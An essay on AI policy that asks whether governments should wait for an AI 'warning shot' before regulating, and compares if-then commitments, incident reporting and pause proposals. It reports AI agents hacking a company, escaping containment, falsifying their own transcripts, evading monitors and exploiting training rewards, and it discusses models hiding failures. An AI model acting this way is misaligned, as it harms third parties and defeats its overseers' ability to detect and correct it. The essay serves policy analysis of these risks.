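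The new law required companies to prove that a drug was effective before selling it, which changed medicine permanently. But this requirement would not have stopped thalidomide, which was an effective sedative. Kefauver's measures to lower prices had been dropped from the bill. The bill passed because of the scandal, but its contents came largely from an existing debate about something else. If an AI accident builds support for a particular bill, legislators will probably bargain over its contents in the same way.

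AI Impacts found that the Three Mile Island accident only reinforced a tightening of nuclear regulation that had already begun. The accident did, however, change how people ran nuclear plants. About 140,000 residents left the area during the accident. A presidential commission then pushed the regulator to improve operator training and emergency planning, and by the end of 1979 the industry had set up its own institute to inspect plants and compare their performance.

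The Three Mile Island accident did not change international law, because almost no radiation escaped and other countries regarded it as an American problem. There was still no treaty requiring governments to warn their neighbours about a nuclear accident when the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986. The Soviet government admitted nothing until workers at a Swedish power station detected the fallout two days later. Within five months of the explosion, governments agreed a treaty on early notification through the International Atomic Energy Agency, which had existed since 1957.

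## The argument for waiting, premise by premise

Within months of the Chernobyl accident, governments agreed on a treaty they had not managed to reach before. People hope for roughly the same response to an AI warning shot. Hardly anyone wants such a frightening event to happen, but some influential people have made a serious argument for holding back strict AI rules until the evidence of danger is clearer.

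### Why anyone would wait

Early rules often aim at the wrong danger. The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (2026) says that when steam trains were new, the authorities worried mainly that passengers would run out of oxygen above 20 miles an hour, and neglected the far greater danger of exploding pressure vessels. Dario Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes a similar problem at Anthropic, which writes safety requirements for its own future models. With a fixed list, he writes, unimportant requirements can easily end up taking 95% of the compliance work, while some of the biggest risks turn out not to be on the list. A company that discovers this can rewrite its own policy much more easily than legislators can rewrite a statute.

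Dean Ball, the former White House adviser, made the fullest case for waiting in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast about AI. "Regulation invites path dependency," he said, meaning that early choices are hard to undo. One of his examples was how future AI systems might learn new skills while in use. Developers might give a model a much larger working memory, in which case rules written for today's models would still more or less fit. Or they might build models that rewrite themselves as they learn, which would bring very different risks. Ball didn't want the law to assume either outcome. "You can do small things now, but you can't take big ambitious steps yet," he said.

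Asking for too much too early can also use up political goodwill. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei complained that some people had demanded extreme measures in 2023 and 2024 without the evidence to justify them, and that this made a backlash inevitable. He thought much stronger action might become necessary, but only with "stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger than we have today". Frazier (2026) hoped that Amodei's principles would lead to a more "evidence-driven approach to AI governance". *Preparing for a warning shot* adds that it may become politically possible to discuss pauses and mandatory oversight only after a concrete incident.

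The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* makes a related argument about the burden of proof. It accepts that precaution is sometimes warranted, but argues that restricting an activity because of harm nobody has yet seen needs a stronger justification, especially if a less restrictive measure could deal with the same risk.

Critics reply that waiting can prevent the evidence from appearing. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that people who reject transparency rules for lack of evidence make that evidence harder to collect. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Ball, pointed out that legislators who act early can see how a rule works and correct it before it is badly needed. He also doubted that AI would ever stop changing long enough for the situation to become clear.

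Ball and Amodei accept part of this, since both supported the transparency rules in California's SB 53. Ball also makes exceptions for well-defined threats. For example, he thinks governments were right to set standards for new encryption before quantum computers can break existing encryption.

Ball and Amodei both changed their minds without waiting for a disaster. Ball had opposed SB 1047, the stricter California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. About a month after the bill's final amendments, OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model that reasoned at length before answering, and Ball concluded that AI was about to improve very quickly. He thought more powerful versions could solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous math problem. Amodei asked for "more serious and binding regulation of AI" in June 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*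 (2026), mainly because of what Mythos could do.

Both men have commercial interests in the outcome. Amodei runs an AI company, and Ball joined OpenAI in June 2026 (Richmond, 2026, *New OpenAI Hire Warns Government Monopoly on AI*), though he had made his case for waiting the previous September. Their changes of mind still show that someone can ask for evidence before strict rules and not rely on an accident to supply it.

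Relying on an accident is a much riskier strategy, because it works only if five things are true:

1. A warning comes before any irreversible harm.
2. People notice it and attribute it to AI.
3. It moves people who have the power to act.
4. Their response fits the larger danger.
5. The response arrives in time and lasts.

### 1. A warning comes before irreversible harm

At least one warning has already come. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked an outside company and, as far as anyone knows, did no irreparable damage. It is still uncertain whether another clear warning will come if governments fail to act on that one.

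*Preparing for a warning shot*, written before the attack, gives several reasons to expect more than one warning shot. Developers retrain and replace their models often, so a model trying to keep its current goals might make a clumsy attempt to escape before its developer changed them. Models are also very good at some tasks and poor at others, so one might badly overestimate its chances of success. Slow or uneven progress would allow more time for such failures. The post did not claim that a high-profile warning was likely, but events have supported its argument.

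Ajeya Cotra wrote in August that the July attack might be the last clear warning, because more capable systems might conceal their failures and companies might cover up problems. She expected that within about six months the most capable agents would be able to keep operating inside an AI company without its knowledge. That period ends around the end of February 2027, so it is too early to judge the forecast.

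The usual reply is that gradual progress yields many warnings, because models will be able to cause trouble well before they can reliably hide it. Events since August give this some support. OpenAI detected the September 20 escape within minutes, and Anthropic found its model's visa applications when it looked for unintended behaviour. But both incidents were milder than the July attack, so they don't contradict Cotra's view that the attack might be the last *major* warning. We also can't tell from the failures people noticed how many they missed. If reports became rarer in 2027, models might have become safer or just better at hiding misbehaviour.

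Warnings also tend to be less convincing the earlier they come. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* defines a convincing warning shot as an event after which more than half of policymakers want to stop AI development. One researcher told its author that they would change their mind only if an AI took control of a data centre, which the author thought would probably be too late. People who demand overwhelming evidence may be waiting for an event that nobody could recover from.

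### 2. People notice it and attribute it to AI

The July attack was a fairly good case for attribution, because OpenAI admitted responsibility within a week of Hugging Face's first announcement. But as Toner points out, the public knows about the attack only because both companies chose to disclose it. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) uses the case to argue for better requirements to share information.

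The victim's identity also helped. Hugging Face is an AI company with staff who could recognise an autonomous attacker, and it chose to make the attack public. *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*, an essay by someone who works for an AI safety organisation, suggests that the public might never have found out if Hugging Face had kept quiet. OpenAI traced the attack through an internal alert, so it might have discovered it anyway, but that doesn't mean it would have announced it. Google confirmed its three cases only after a newspaper asked.

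Other victims would be less able to work out what had happened. Months after the attacks on Minnesota's water systems, nobody has publicly established whether the hackers used AI.

Holly Elmore imagines a much worse case, in which an AI running intensive-care equipment kills several thousand patients because it decides this would minimise costs and suffering. One hospital blames a power cut, another blames a faulty update, and a victim's family suspects murder. By the time investigators find the real cause, much of the public has lost interest. Elmore has the AI kill in many different ways, which makes the cause harder to find. If the same machine failed in the same way at hundreds of hospitals, investigators would suspect its supplier almost at once.

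An AI developer's logs can also reveal the cause, but only if the model runs on the developer's computers and the developer checks the logs. The public therefore depends heavily on the company with the most to lose to investigate and report its findings honestly.

### 3. It moves people who have power

Some people do change their minds after an event. *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones* is a first-person account by someone who had scoffed at the idea that an AI might break out during a laboratory evaluation. After the Hugging Face incident, the writer came to see a serious loss of control as the path the world was on by default. This is one person who already worked in the field, so it is weak evidence about legislators.

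Many people who publicly called the attack a warning were already worried before it happened. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research told Kahn and Forlini that the attack was "clear evidence that society currently doesn't know how to build them fully safely". A week after OpenAI's admission, Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* observed that few people seemed ready to acknowledge what the attack implied. People could also see the attack as a fault to fix, as Gwern would expect.

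Even leaders who are thoroughly frightened might not slow down. The economist David Tan has developed a mathematical argument for this since December 2025, and the current version is Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. Two rivals, such as the United States and China, race to deploy AGI. Whoever deploys first pays a cost, I. With probability p the AGI is safe, and the winner gains its value, V. Otherwise there is a disaster that costs each rival D, no matter which of them caused it. If the loser of the race gets nothing, the expected payoffs are:

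Deploy first: pV − (1 − p)D − I

Let the rival deploy first: −(1 − p)D

The disaster term is the same in both lines, and it cancels when a rival compares them. So going first is better whenever pV is greater than I, however bad the disaster would be.

As an example with invented numbers, let V be 20, p be 0.8 and I be 10, and suppose that a warning shot convinces both rivals that a disaster would mean a loss of 200 instead of 100.

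| | Before the warning (D = 100) | After the warning (D = 200) |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy first | −14 | −34 |
| Let the rival deploy first | −20 | −40 |
| Advantage of going first | 6 | 6 |

Both rivals expect to lose by deploying, but each deploys anyway because letting the other go first looks worse. Tan calls the range of AGI values in which this happens the "suicide region". In the example, the region runs from 12.5, above which a rival will deploy, to 37.5, above which deployment has a positive expected payoff. After the warning, the upper limit rises to 62.5 and the lower limit stays at 12.5, so the region grows.

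A warning could even speed up the race. If each rival believes that its own AGI has an 80% chance of being safe and the other's only 70%, each will think that going first also reduces the risk of disaster by ten percentage points. That reduction is worth 10 when D, the harm from a disaster, is 100 and 20 when D is 200, so the more each side fears disaster, the more it wants to go first. Tan concludes that a warning shot will help only if it changes the payoffs, for example by penalizing whoever deploys an unsafe AGI.

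The cancellation is correct, but it depends on Tan giving each rival only two options, going first or letting the other go first. The table leaves out the outcome that a warning is supposed to bring about, in which neither deploys yet. That outcome would give both a payoff of zero in this example, far better than −14 or −20. Tan discusses a 2025 paper by Abraham, Kavner and Moon at the research organisation RAND, which models rivals who can still choose whether to cooperate. They find that mutual restraint can be stable if the cost of a misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of going first. A warning that raised the perceived cost could then stop the race. Tan replies that the race is already under way, so each side has to assume that the other will continue.

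A warning may also change the estimate of p, which does not cancel out when comparing going first with waiting. The Hugging Face incident taught people more about how readily AI misbehaves than about how bad a catastrophe would be. If a warning cut p from 0.8 to 0.4 for both rivals, with D still at 100, deploying first would give −62 and letting the other go first would give −60. Each would then prefer to wait, unless the prize were big enough. With V at 1,000, going first would still be better by 390.

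Tan's assumption that the winner takes nearly everything is also open to doubt. OpenAI paused some of its training and Anthropic held Mythos back from the public, and neither fell out of the race. A short pause risks much less than letting a rival have AGI. But companies in the same country also have a government that can bind them all at once, which two rival states lack. Tan's model gives a good reason to doubt that fear alone will be enough to stop the race. Whether frightened leaders would keep racing depends largely on whether they believe their rivals would stop too.

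### 4. The response fits the larger danger

Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, argues that people respond well to a warning only if they have been prepared for it. They must already know what such an event would mean, recognise it quickly, and see what to do next. Otherwise, she expects them to be confused or simply get used to the tragedy. When she saw ChatGPT hold a conversation, for example, she had studied enough linguistics and computer science to conclude that AI would surpass people in her lifetime. She left her job in another field and started the group within months.

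She also blames experts for wasting warnings. She says everyone in AI safety once agreed that seeing an AI deceive its trainers would be a reason to stop. When an Anthropic experiment found something like that, researchers argued over whether it was what they had meant, and the chance to act on it passed. The agreement was probably never that complete, but the argument did make it harder for outsiders to know what to think.

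The response to Mythos supports Elmore's view that people see the danger they have prepared for. Officials responded even though they had spent little time thinking about rogue AI, but bank regulators had spent years preparing for cyberattacks, and they treated Mythos as a cyber threat.

It also explains the common worry that the July attack, in which a company lost control of its AI, would lead only to cybersecurity rules. Better security at Hugging Face would have protected the company but would not have changed the agents' willingness to attack it. Platformer reports that one early response was an industry alliance for open security tools. Meanwhile, Tech Policy Press' *The OpenAI Hugging Face incident demands urgent congressional oversight* points out that developers still largely decided how to evaluate their models, when a model was safe enough to deploy, and what to disclose.

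A narrow warning can lead to a broader proposal, though. Amodei wrote his June 2026 essay mainly because of a model's hacking skills, but he asked for compulsory testing by outsiders in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. He wanted the government to be able to block any model that failed. He modelled the proposal on aircraft regulation and acknowledged that it might soon be too weak. He had been thinking about the other dangers for years, which again fits Elmore's account.

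A response can also make the danger worse. When the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in 1957, frightened Americans demanded faster progress, and Congress spent heavily on science education and space technology. Politicians who see an AI incident mainly as proof of how powerful AI is might also push for faster progress. Strict rules in one country could also slow its careful developers while careless ones elsewhere carried on.

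Governments can also discourage future warnings by how they respond to earlier ones. The export controls of June 2026 affected Anthropic, which had publicly disclosed what Mythos could do. Officials had a separate reason for the controls, which was that Fable's safeguards could be bypassed, but another company might still conclude that it is safer to disclose less.

### 5. The response arrives in time and lasts

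Governments moved quickly after Mythos, but they had to improvise. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* reports that the White House had no specific authority to block a model and no concrete thresholds for doing so, and relied on a request that Anthropic could in theory have ignored. Ball called the result "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime" and, Richmond reports, complained that about fifteen people were making up AI governance as they went along. Ball had wanted to wait because early rules might be bad, but the government's lack of preparation produced an arrangement he also disliked. He could fairly reply that officials can drop an informal arrangement more easily than Congress can repeal a bad statute.

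Lasting institutions take longer to build. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock argue that governments will need years to develop the capacity to govern transformative AI, so they cannot wait until the AI exists before starting. Amodei welcomed the first government actions after Mythos but worried that they were already "at least a year out of step" with the technology.

The delays in earlier cases show how much AI could change in the meantime. California enacted its chatbot law almost a year after Megan Garcia sued Character.AI. If the length of software tasks that AI can complete kept doubling every 3.6 months, METR's estimate of the current pace, then in twelve months it would grow by a factor of:

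2^(12/3.6) ≈ 10

The factor would be about 39 for the nineteen months between the school deepfakes and the Take It Down Act. A model that can do tasks ten times as long isn't necessarily ten times as dangerous, and the trend may not continue. But if legislators start writing a law after an incident, the models involved will probably be well out of date by the time they finish.

*The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones* describes once finding comfort in the idea that society would have five or ten years to react. It still predicts a reaction, but says this "could easily be far, far too slow". 80,000 Hours gave Ball's argument the heading "The case for regulating at the last possible moment", but nobody has a reliable way to identify that moment before it passes.

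A response must also last after attention moves on. The June export controls lasted 18 days, and President Trump rescinded his predecessor's executive order on AI. But lasting is an advantage only if the rule is good, and Ball fears a badly aimed law that is written in a panic and never corrected.

### Putting numbers on the argument

Invented probabilities show how quickly uncertainty builds up. In the table, each one assumes that everything above it has happened.

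| What has to happen | Probability | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| A warning comes before irreversible harm | 0.9 | 90% |
| People notice it and attribute it to AI | 0.7 | 63% |
| It moves people who have power | 0.6 | 38% |
| Their response fits the larger danger | 0.4 | 15% |

Three of the four probabilities are above 50%, but the chance of a fitting response is only 15%, without accounting for timing. If such a response had a 50% chance of arriving in time and lasting, the overall chance would drop to about 8%.

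The lowest probability has the most room for improvement. Making a warning certain would raise the overall probability from 15% to only 17%, whereas doubling the chance that the response fits would raise it to 30%. More alarming incidents would therefore improve the odds only slightly, and they might hurt people.

Someone more optimistic about governments could choose higher numbers. The 15% is the chance that one warning would lead to a fitting response. It is not the overall chance of getting good AI rules, because legislators sometimes act without an incident, as California and New York did in 2025.

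Several warnings could improve the odds a great deal. Once a warning has come, its chance of passing the other three tests is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.168. Suppose there is a 90% chance that five warnings come before irreversible harm, and otherwise none does. If the five were independent, like five rolls of a die, the chance that at least one led to a fitting response would be:

0.9 × (1 − 0.832⁵) ≈ 0.54

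That is much better than 15%, and it is the main attraction of waiting if AI does fail often and mildly. But the warnings would not be independent trials. They would reach many of the same legislators, with the same disagreements and often the same donors. A company that could legally keep one incident secret could usually keep the next one secret too.

To see how much this matters, suppose there is only a one-in-three chance that the political system is capable of a fitting response at all. If it is, each warning succeeds with probability 0.504, and if it isn't, every warning fails. The average chance per warning is still 0.168, but the chance that at least one of the five succeeds is now:

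0.9 × ⅓ × (1 − 0.496⁵) ≈ 0.29

Under these assumptions, even a hundred warnings could not raise the chance above 30%. Each failure would also make success less likely next time. After three warnings without a fitting response, the probability that the system was capable of one would fall from 33% to about 6%.

A real warning can also change the chance that people notice and act on later ones. People may get used to incidents that do little harm, but an early warning can leave behind a draft law or officials who understand the next one better. The bills that members of Congress wrote in the autumn of 2026 may help in this way. But later warnings will come from more capable models, and if Cotra is right about concealment, people will be less likely to notice them as the danger grows.

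## Policies that depend on an incident, and policies that do not

If AI failures become harder to notice, policies that depend on an alarming accident will become less likely to work. Several measures can reduce this dependence. Developers can commit to acting on test results, so that nobody has to be harmed first. Officials and campaigners can prepare their response in advance, governments can require companies to disclose and explain their failures, and legislators can restrict AI development now.

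### If-then commitments

*If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) describes commitments in which a developer promises that if a model has a particular dangerous capability, particular protections will be in place. If they aren't ready, the developer delays releasing the model, or even developing it. Holden Karnofsky, who wrote the paper and helped develop the idea in 2023, calls the capability a "tripwire".

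His main example is a model that can coach someone through making a chemical or biological weapon. The person might have a college education, $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise. A model that gave this person more than about a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe would cross the tripwire. The developer would then have to store it where terrorists were very unlikely to steal it, and could release it only if determined users would reliably fail to get such advice from it. A developer that couldn't meet both conditions shouldn't even keep the model.

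Nobody can safely run that experiment, so developers use easier tests, such as questions about biology. A model that does badly on an easy test is probably far from the tripwire, but one that does well may or may not be close. Karnofsky therefore suggests leaving a margin and acting early.

People who disagree about how soon AI will become dangerous can support the same commitment, because those who expect no danger expect it to require little more than the tests. A follow-up, Karnofsky's *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024), proposed six candidate tripwires. He now works at Anthropic on its own set of such commitments, the Responsible Scaling Policy, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Holden Karnofsky*.

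Karnofsky didn't expect voluntary promises to stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities. He hoped regulators could start turning the workable promises into law after about two years. He accepted that, until then, companies might want escape clauses in case a less careful rival got ahead. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI adopted a similar clause in April 2025, when it said it would consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a comparable one.

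### OpenAI reaches its own threshold

Anthropic kept a commitment of this kind in May 2025, when it put stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4. The safeguards were ready at launch, so keeping the commitment didn't require a long delay.

OpenAI's record is more mixed. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for each type of danger. In February 2026 GPT-5.3-Codex became the company's first model to reach High for hacking. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of skipping the safeguards against misbehaviour that the framework requires before large-scale internal use. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods, and conceded that it had no definitive test for that ability (Fortune (2026)). The condition about working independently appears in the framework's description of the risk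 but not in its list of required safeguards, so the watchdog's reading fits the text better.

Under OpenAI's policy, a model reaches Critical for hacking if it can find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. OpenAI promised to "halt further development" of such a model until the company had specified good enough safeguards.

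Several policy experts thought the models that attacked Hugging Face had already crossed this line, according to *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...* (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI didn't answer Nolan's questions about it. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, agreed but pointed out that the phrase "all severity levels" left room for dispute. OpenAI later wrote that it had rated one of the two models, GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. It has never publicly rated the prototype that did most of the hacking as Critical.

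It did eventually apply the label to Astra, a model that had no part in the attack.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI concluded or did |
|---|---|
| August 7 | Could not rule out that Astra was Critical, and paused work on it that fell short of new security requirements |
| August 28 | Restarted its large paused training run |
| September 1 | Concluded that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were sufficient |
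| September 3 | Released Astra, with its most advanced hacking abilities limited to a small group of testers |

OpenAI partly kept its promise. It slowed down because of a test result, before Astra had hurt anyone, which is how an if-then commitment is supposed to work. Fortune reported that the company had never before paused any development for safety reasons. But some work on Astra continued throughout, and OpenAI released it only 27 days after the first warning. The framework allowed this because it requires a halt only until OpenAI has specified the safeguards, and OpenAI decides whether they are good enough.

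OpenAI had some evidence that its requirements were good enough. *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a test built from the hardest tasks in the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face attack. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into surrounding systems in 56% of trials, whereas Astra never did. However, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra's written reasoning is less useful than Sol's for catching misbehaviour, and that Astra could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers told it to. The requirements for training were not good enough, because an agent escaped on September 20, which was 23 days after the large run restarted.

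In August OpenAI also announced that it was rewriting the framework, most of which dates from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The new version may well be better, but a promise gives weak protection if the company can rewrite it just when it is supposed to apply. California's SB 53 doesn't solve this problem. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group ARI, points out that the law sets no minimum standard for a company's commitments and lets the company drop one by publishing the change.

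### Preparing the response in advance

Another strategy is to prepare politicians to act well after an incident, since they may not act before one. Its supporters draft bills beforehand, agree on definitions, and explain to officials and the public what a particular kind of failure would mean. Some want a written plan for the first 72 hours, the first week and the first month after an incident, covering who will explain the event, who will brief politicians and which rule to ask for.

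Speed matters because the first plausible explanation of a crisis often becomes the accepted one. A developer will usually describe a failure as a fault in one product, so anyone who thinks it reveals a wider problem has to make that case while journalists are still working out what happened.

SB 53's definition of a reportable incident didn't clearly cover the July attack, and an executive order in California has since directed officials to recommend a definition that would. If they had agreed on it a year earlier, the state might have had a right to information about the attack from the start.

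Preparation can also help when a danger grows too gradually for any single event to stand out. In experiments by Rachit Dubey and colleagues, people judged the impact of climate change to be greater when a chart showed whether a lake froze each winter than when it showed temperatures. An AI safety institute could similarly report each year whether any model had escaped from a standard test environment. Officials might find a change from "no" to "yes" easier to understand than a rising curve.

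A plan made before an incident may still fail if the incident differs from the one people prepared for, or if politicians don't pass the bill, as happened with the DEFIANCE Act. Acting also gets harder as businesses come to rely on an AI system, because switching it off costs more and a quick patch becomes more tempting.

Preparing policies for an incident can also create perverse incentives. A campaign group whose plan depends on an incident benefits from one, so it may exaggerate minor failures until people stop listening, or put less effort into preventing the next incident. Developers who expect every disclosure to trigger a prepared crackdown have more reason to withhold information. The best protection is to draft proposals that would be worth passing even without an incident.

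### Making incidents visible

Reporting rules are meant to get information to people outside the company. In April 2026, before the Hugging Face attack, Gomez and colleagues proposed criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response. An assessor works through eight questions:

1. Did AI help cause the event?
2. Do existing rules exclude it, as they often do for military uses?
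3. Did an AI help with a weapon of mass destruction, did someone steal a model's weights, or did a developer lose control of a model? If so, the case goes straight to international coordination, even if nobody has been harmed.
4. Does it share a cause with other recent incidents? If so, the assessor judges them together.
5. What kind of harm did it do, and how severe was it?
6. Does containing it require several countries to cooperate?
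7. Has it done permanent damage in one country that affects others?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a weakness elsewhere?

The researchers tried the criteria on ten cases. "Escalate" means countries should coordinate a response, "alert" means they should share information or offer help, and "discard" means no international response is needed.

| Result | Cases |
|---|---|
| Escalate | State-sponsored espionage using AI; sexual deepfakes made with Grok; psychological harm to chatbot users; influence campaigns funded by Russian military intelligence; data poisoning involving several AI agents |
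| Alert | An exposed database on a platform for AI agents; an autonomous agent that pursued its own strategy |
| Discard | An alleged plot to use the poison ricin; military targeting with AI; a failure to pass on a credible warning about public safety |

The Hugging Face attack would probably have met the third criterion, since OpenAI lost control of its agents, although the agent that pursued its own strategy led only to an alert. The criteria would still have suited the attack better than SB 53, which in most cases covers an incident only if someone has been hurt. They are modelled on the World Health Organization's rule that countries must report even a single case of smallpox.

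Ten cases chosen by the people who wrote the criteria are a limited test. The results also depended on judgement, since the deepfakes and the psychological harm both led to escalation although neither reached the required severity in any one category on the numerical scale. Some of a chatbot's millions of users suffer psychological harm every day, so an alarm triggered by any such harm would never stop. Gomez and colleagues suggest copying banks, which know roughly how much fraud to expect and investigate when losses rise above that level.

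Reporting an incident doesn't establish what caused it. LaRoche (2026) points out in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, in Lawfare, that the California, New York and Illinois laws require developers to report incidents but don't specify what investigation should follow or what evidence to keep. Under SB 53, a report needs little more than a date, a brief account of what happened, and a statement of why the law applies and whether the company was using the model internally. A company could file this report and then delete its logs. Even complete logs may need expert examination, since some of OpenAI's agents falsified their own transcripts during the July attack, according to Herbosch.

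The Institute for Law & AI, in recommendations that accompany Herbosch's article, proposes several changes to SB 53:

- Developers would have to report escapes, AI-run cyberattacks and thefts of unreleased models whether or not anyone was harmed, and near misses as well.
- They would have to keep the evidence for five years.
- The state could demand records and testimony, examine the systems with outside experts and publish what it found.
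- The duty would cover all of a frontier developer's general-purpose models. SB 53 covers only those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and the public doesn't know whether OpenAI's prototype exceeded that.

*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes a stricter system. Before releasing a model, a developer would write down its argument that the model doesn't threaten national security. Anything that weakened a claim in that argument would count as an incident, so the definition can cover failures that nobody thought to list in a statute. The developer would have 24 hours to report an incident, and the government could then investigate and require every relevant developer to fix the same weakness. But the proposal applies to models already released to the public, so it could miss an escape by an internal prototype.

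Reporting works only if companies recognise incidents and accept that they have to report them. In May 2026 OpenAI's agents flooded RubyGems, a public software library, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' passwords and other credentials. OpenAI did not report this to the EU's AI Office, according to Herbosch, who thinks legal uncertainty may be part of the reason. He suggests protecting companies that report from penalties, as aviation regulators do. That would probably lead to more reports, but it could also let a careless company off lightly.

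A reporting law also needs qualified people in government to read the reports, or it won't achieve much. Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* cites a survey by the AI Whistleblower Initiative in which every respondent who worked for a frontier developer had little or no confidence that the government would understand their concerns and act on them. People who answer such a survey may be unusually worried.

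### Acting without waiting

Yudkowsky and Soares's organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wants governments to halt the development of more capable AI now. Its researchers have drafted an international agreement that would monitor large collections of AI chips and limit the computing power used to train models.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* that AI developers cannot learn from accidents as other engineers do. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA traced the probable cause to a damaged wire near a leaking coolant pipe. Its engineers understood every part of the spacecraft, and six of their seven later attempts to land on the Moon succeeded. When an AI misbehaves, nobody can examine its workings in the same detail.

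The aftermath of the July attack is some evidence against this. OpenAI found that its training had rewarded agents for exploiting their environment, and Astra did not repeat the behaviour in tests. But OpenAI learned only how to change a model's behaviour in tests, which is much less than NASA knew about its spacecraft.

Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that even a catastrophe may not lead governments to act. For example, a laboratory leak was at least a possible cause of COVID-19, yet experiments that make viruses more dangerous were continuing largely unrestricted worldwide in August 2025.

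*Retroactive If-Then Commitments* reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. It asks readers to imagine the commitments people would have written in 2020, such as a promise to pause if an AI deceived its developers or pretended to share their goals. AIs have since done such things, so the essay concludes that companies should pause. The argument's weakness is that nobody made those promises. It is easy to choose a trigger once you know it has been met, and someone writing in 2020 might have specified a far more capable AI.

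A halt would delay new medicines and deny defenders better tools for finding software flaws. Even OpenAI's limits on Astra's hacking abilities will block some legitimate security work, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

Enforcement is probably a bigger obstacle. Every country able to train advanced models would have to take part, and Karnofsky warns that patchy enforcement of any restriction could leave careful developers behind careless ones. Training methods also keep improving, so a fixed limit on computing power would allow more capable models each year. An agreement would have to keep lowering the limit, which would affect more and more ordinary computer users.

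Legislators can also act early without stopping development, for example by requiring tests before a company uses a new model. Critics usually object that the evidence is too limited to justify regulation and that premature safeguards could stifle innovation, objections that California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) summarised in its analysis of SB 53. A Lawfare reply to Frazier, Dean Ball and Alan Rozenshtein accepts many of their criticisms of particular AI bills but argues that these don't justify waiting. No law is perfect, and the reply argues that these bills, including New York's RAISE Act, are far better than most.

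That is a good answer to people who demand a flawless bill, but early laws can still fail to cover what later goes wrong. SB 53 passed without a disaster and then didn't cover the first serious escape. A halt is less likely to have such a gap because it doesn't depend on predicting how AI will fail, but it is much less likely to pass.

### A containment failure tomorrow

Suppose a regulator learns that an unreleased model escaped from a test and broke into a payroll company. Nobody was hurt, and the developer says it has fixed the flaw. The regulator's options depend on which strategy the government chose earlier.

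| Strategy already in place | What the regulator can do first | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| If-then commitments | Ask whether the model had crossed a threshold and whether the developer took the promised step | The developer ran the tests and may dispute what the threshold means |
| A prepared response | Brief ministers using an agreed definition and give them a finished bill | The bill may not fit the incident, or ministers may not want it |
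| Mandatory reporting and investigation | Secure the logs and the model, send investigators and warn other developers | The developer may have missed other victims, and may be free to carry on testing |
| Compulsory approval of tests | Suspend the developer's permission to run them | The regulator may have approved this test |
| A halt on more capable models | Treat the model's existence as a violation | The developer may be in a country that never agreed |

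Approval, a halt, or an if-then commitment that required better isolation for a model this capable might have prevented the break-in. Reporting and a prepared response help mainly with the next incident.

If the government had chosen none of these, it would need to secure the evidence before turning to legislation, because deleted logs cannot be recovered. Investigators need those logs to establish whether the model had crossed a threshold and whether a drafted bill would have prevented the attack. As of December 2026, a US regulator would mostly depend on the developer's cooperation, because the federal practices for handling such incidents are voluntary.

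### Disasters and demonstrations

Some people who expect governments to act only after a disaster half hope for one, though its victims would not have agreed to suffer for a better AI policy. Causing a disaster deliberately would be far worse, and would probably backfire. Steve Kramer said he had wanted his fake Biden calls to be a wake-up call about AI, but much of the response focused on punishing him. A staged accident would also give sceptics a reason to dismiss real accidents.

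A safe demonstration can provide some of the same evidence as an incident without harming anyone. In OpenAI's test of GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, the model kept trying to break into systems it had no reason to touch, much as the agents had in July, but it did so in a simulated environment. Researchers could show such a test to legislators and repeat it with each new model.

However, demonstrations are easier to dismiss than accidents. Yudkowsky and Soares note that when AIs tried to escape in earlier experiments, people could object that the scenarios were contrived or that the models were only playing a role. A more realistic test answers that objection but can be more dangerous. OpenAI's July evaluation was meant to be a contained test of hacking skills, and Anthropic's models attacked three real organisations during exercises that were supposed to be fictional. Anyone planning a demonstration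 therefore needs to show that it will stay contained even if the model behaves as badly as they fear.
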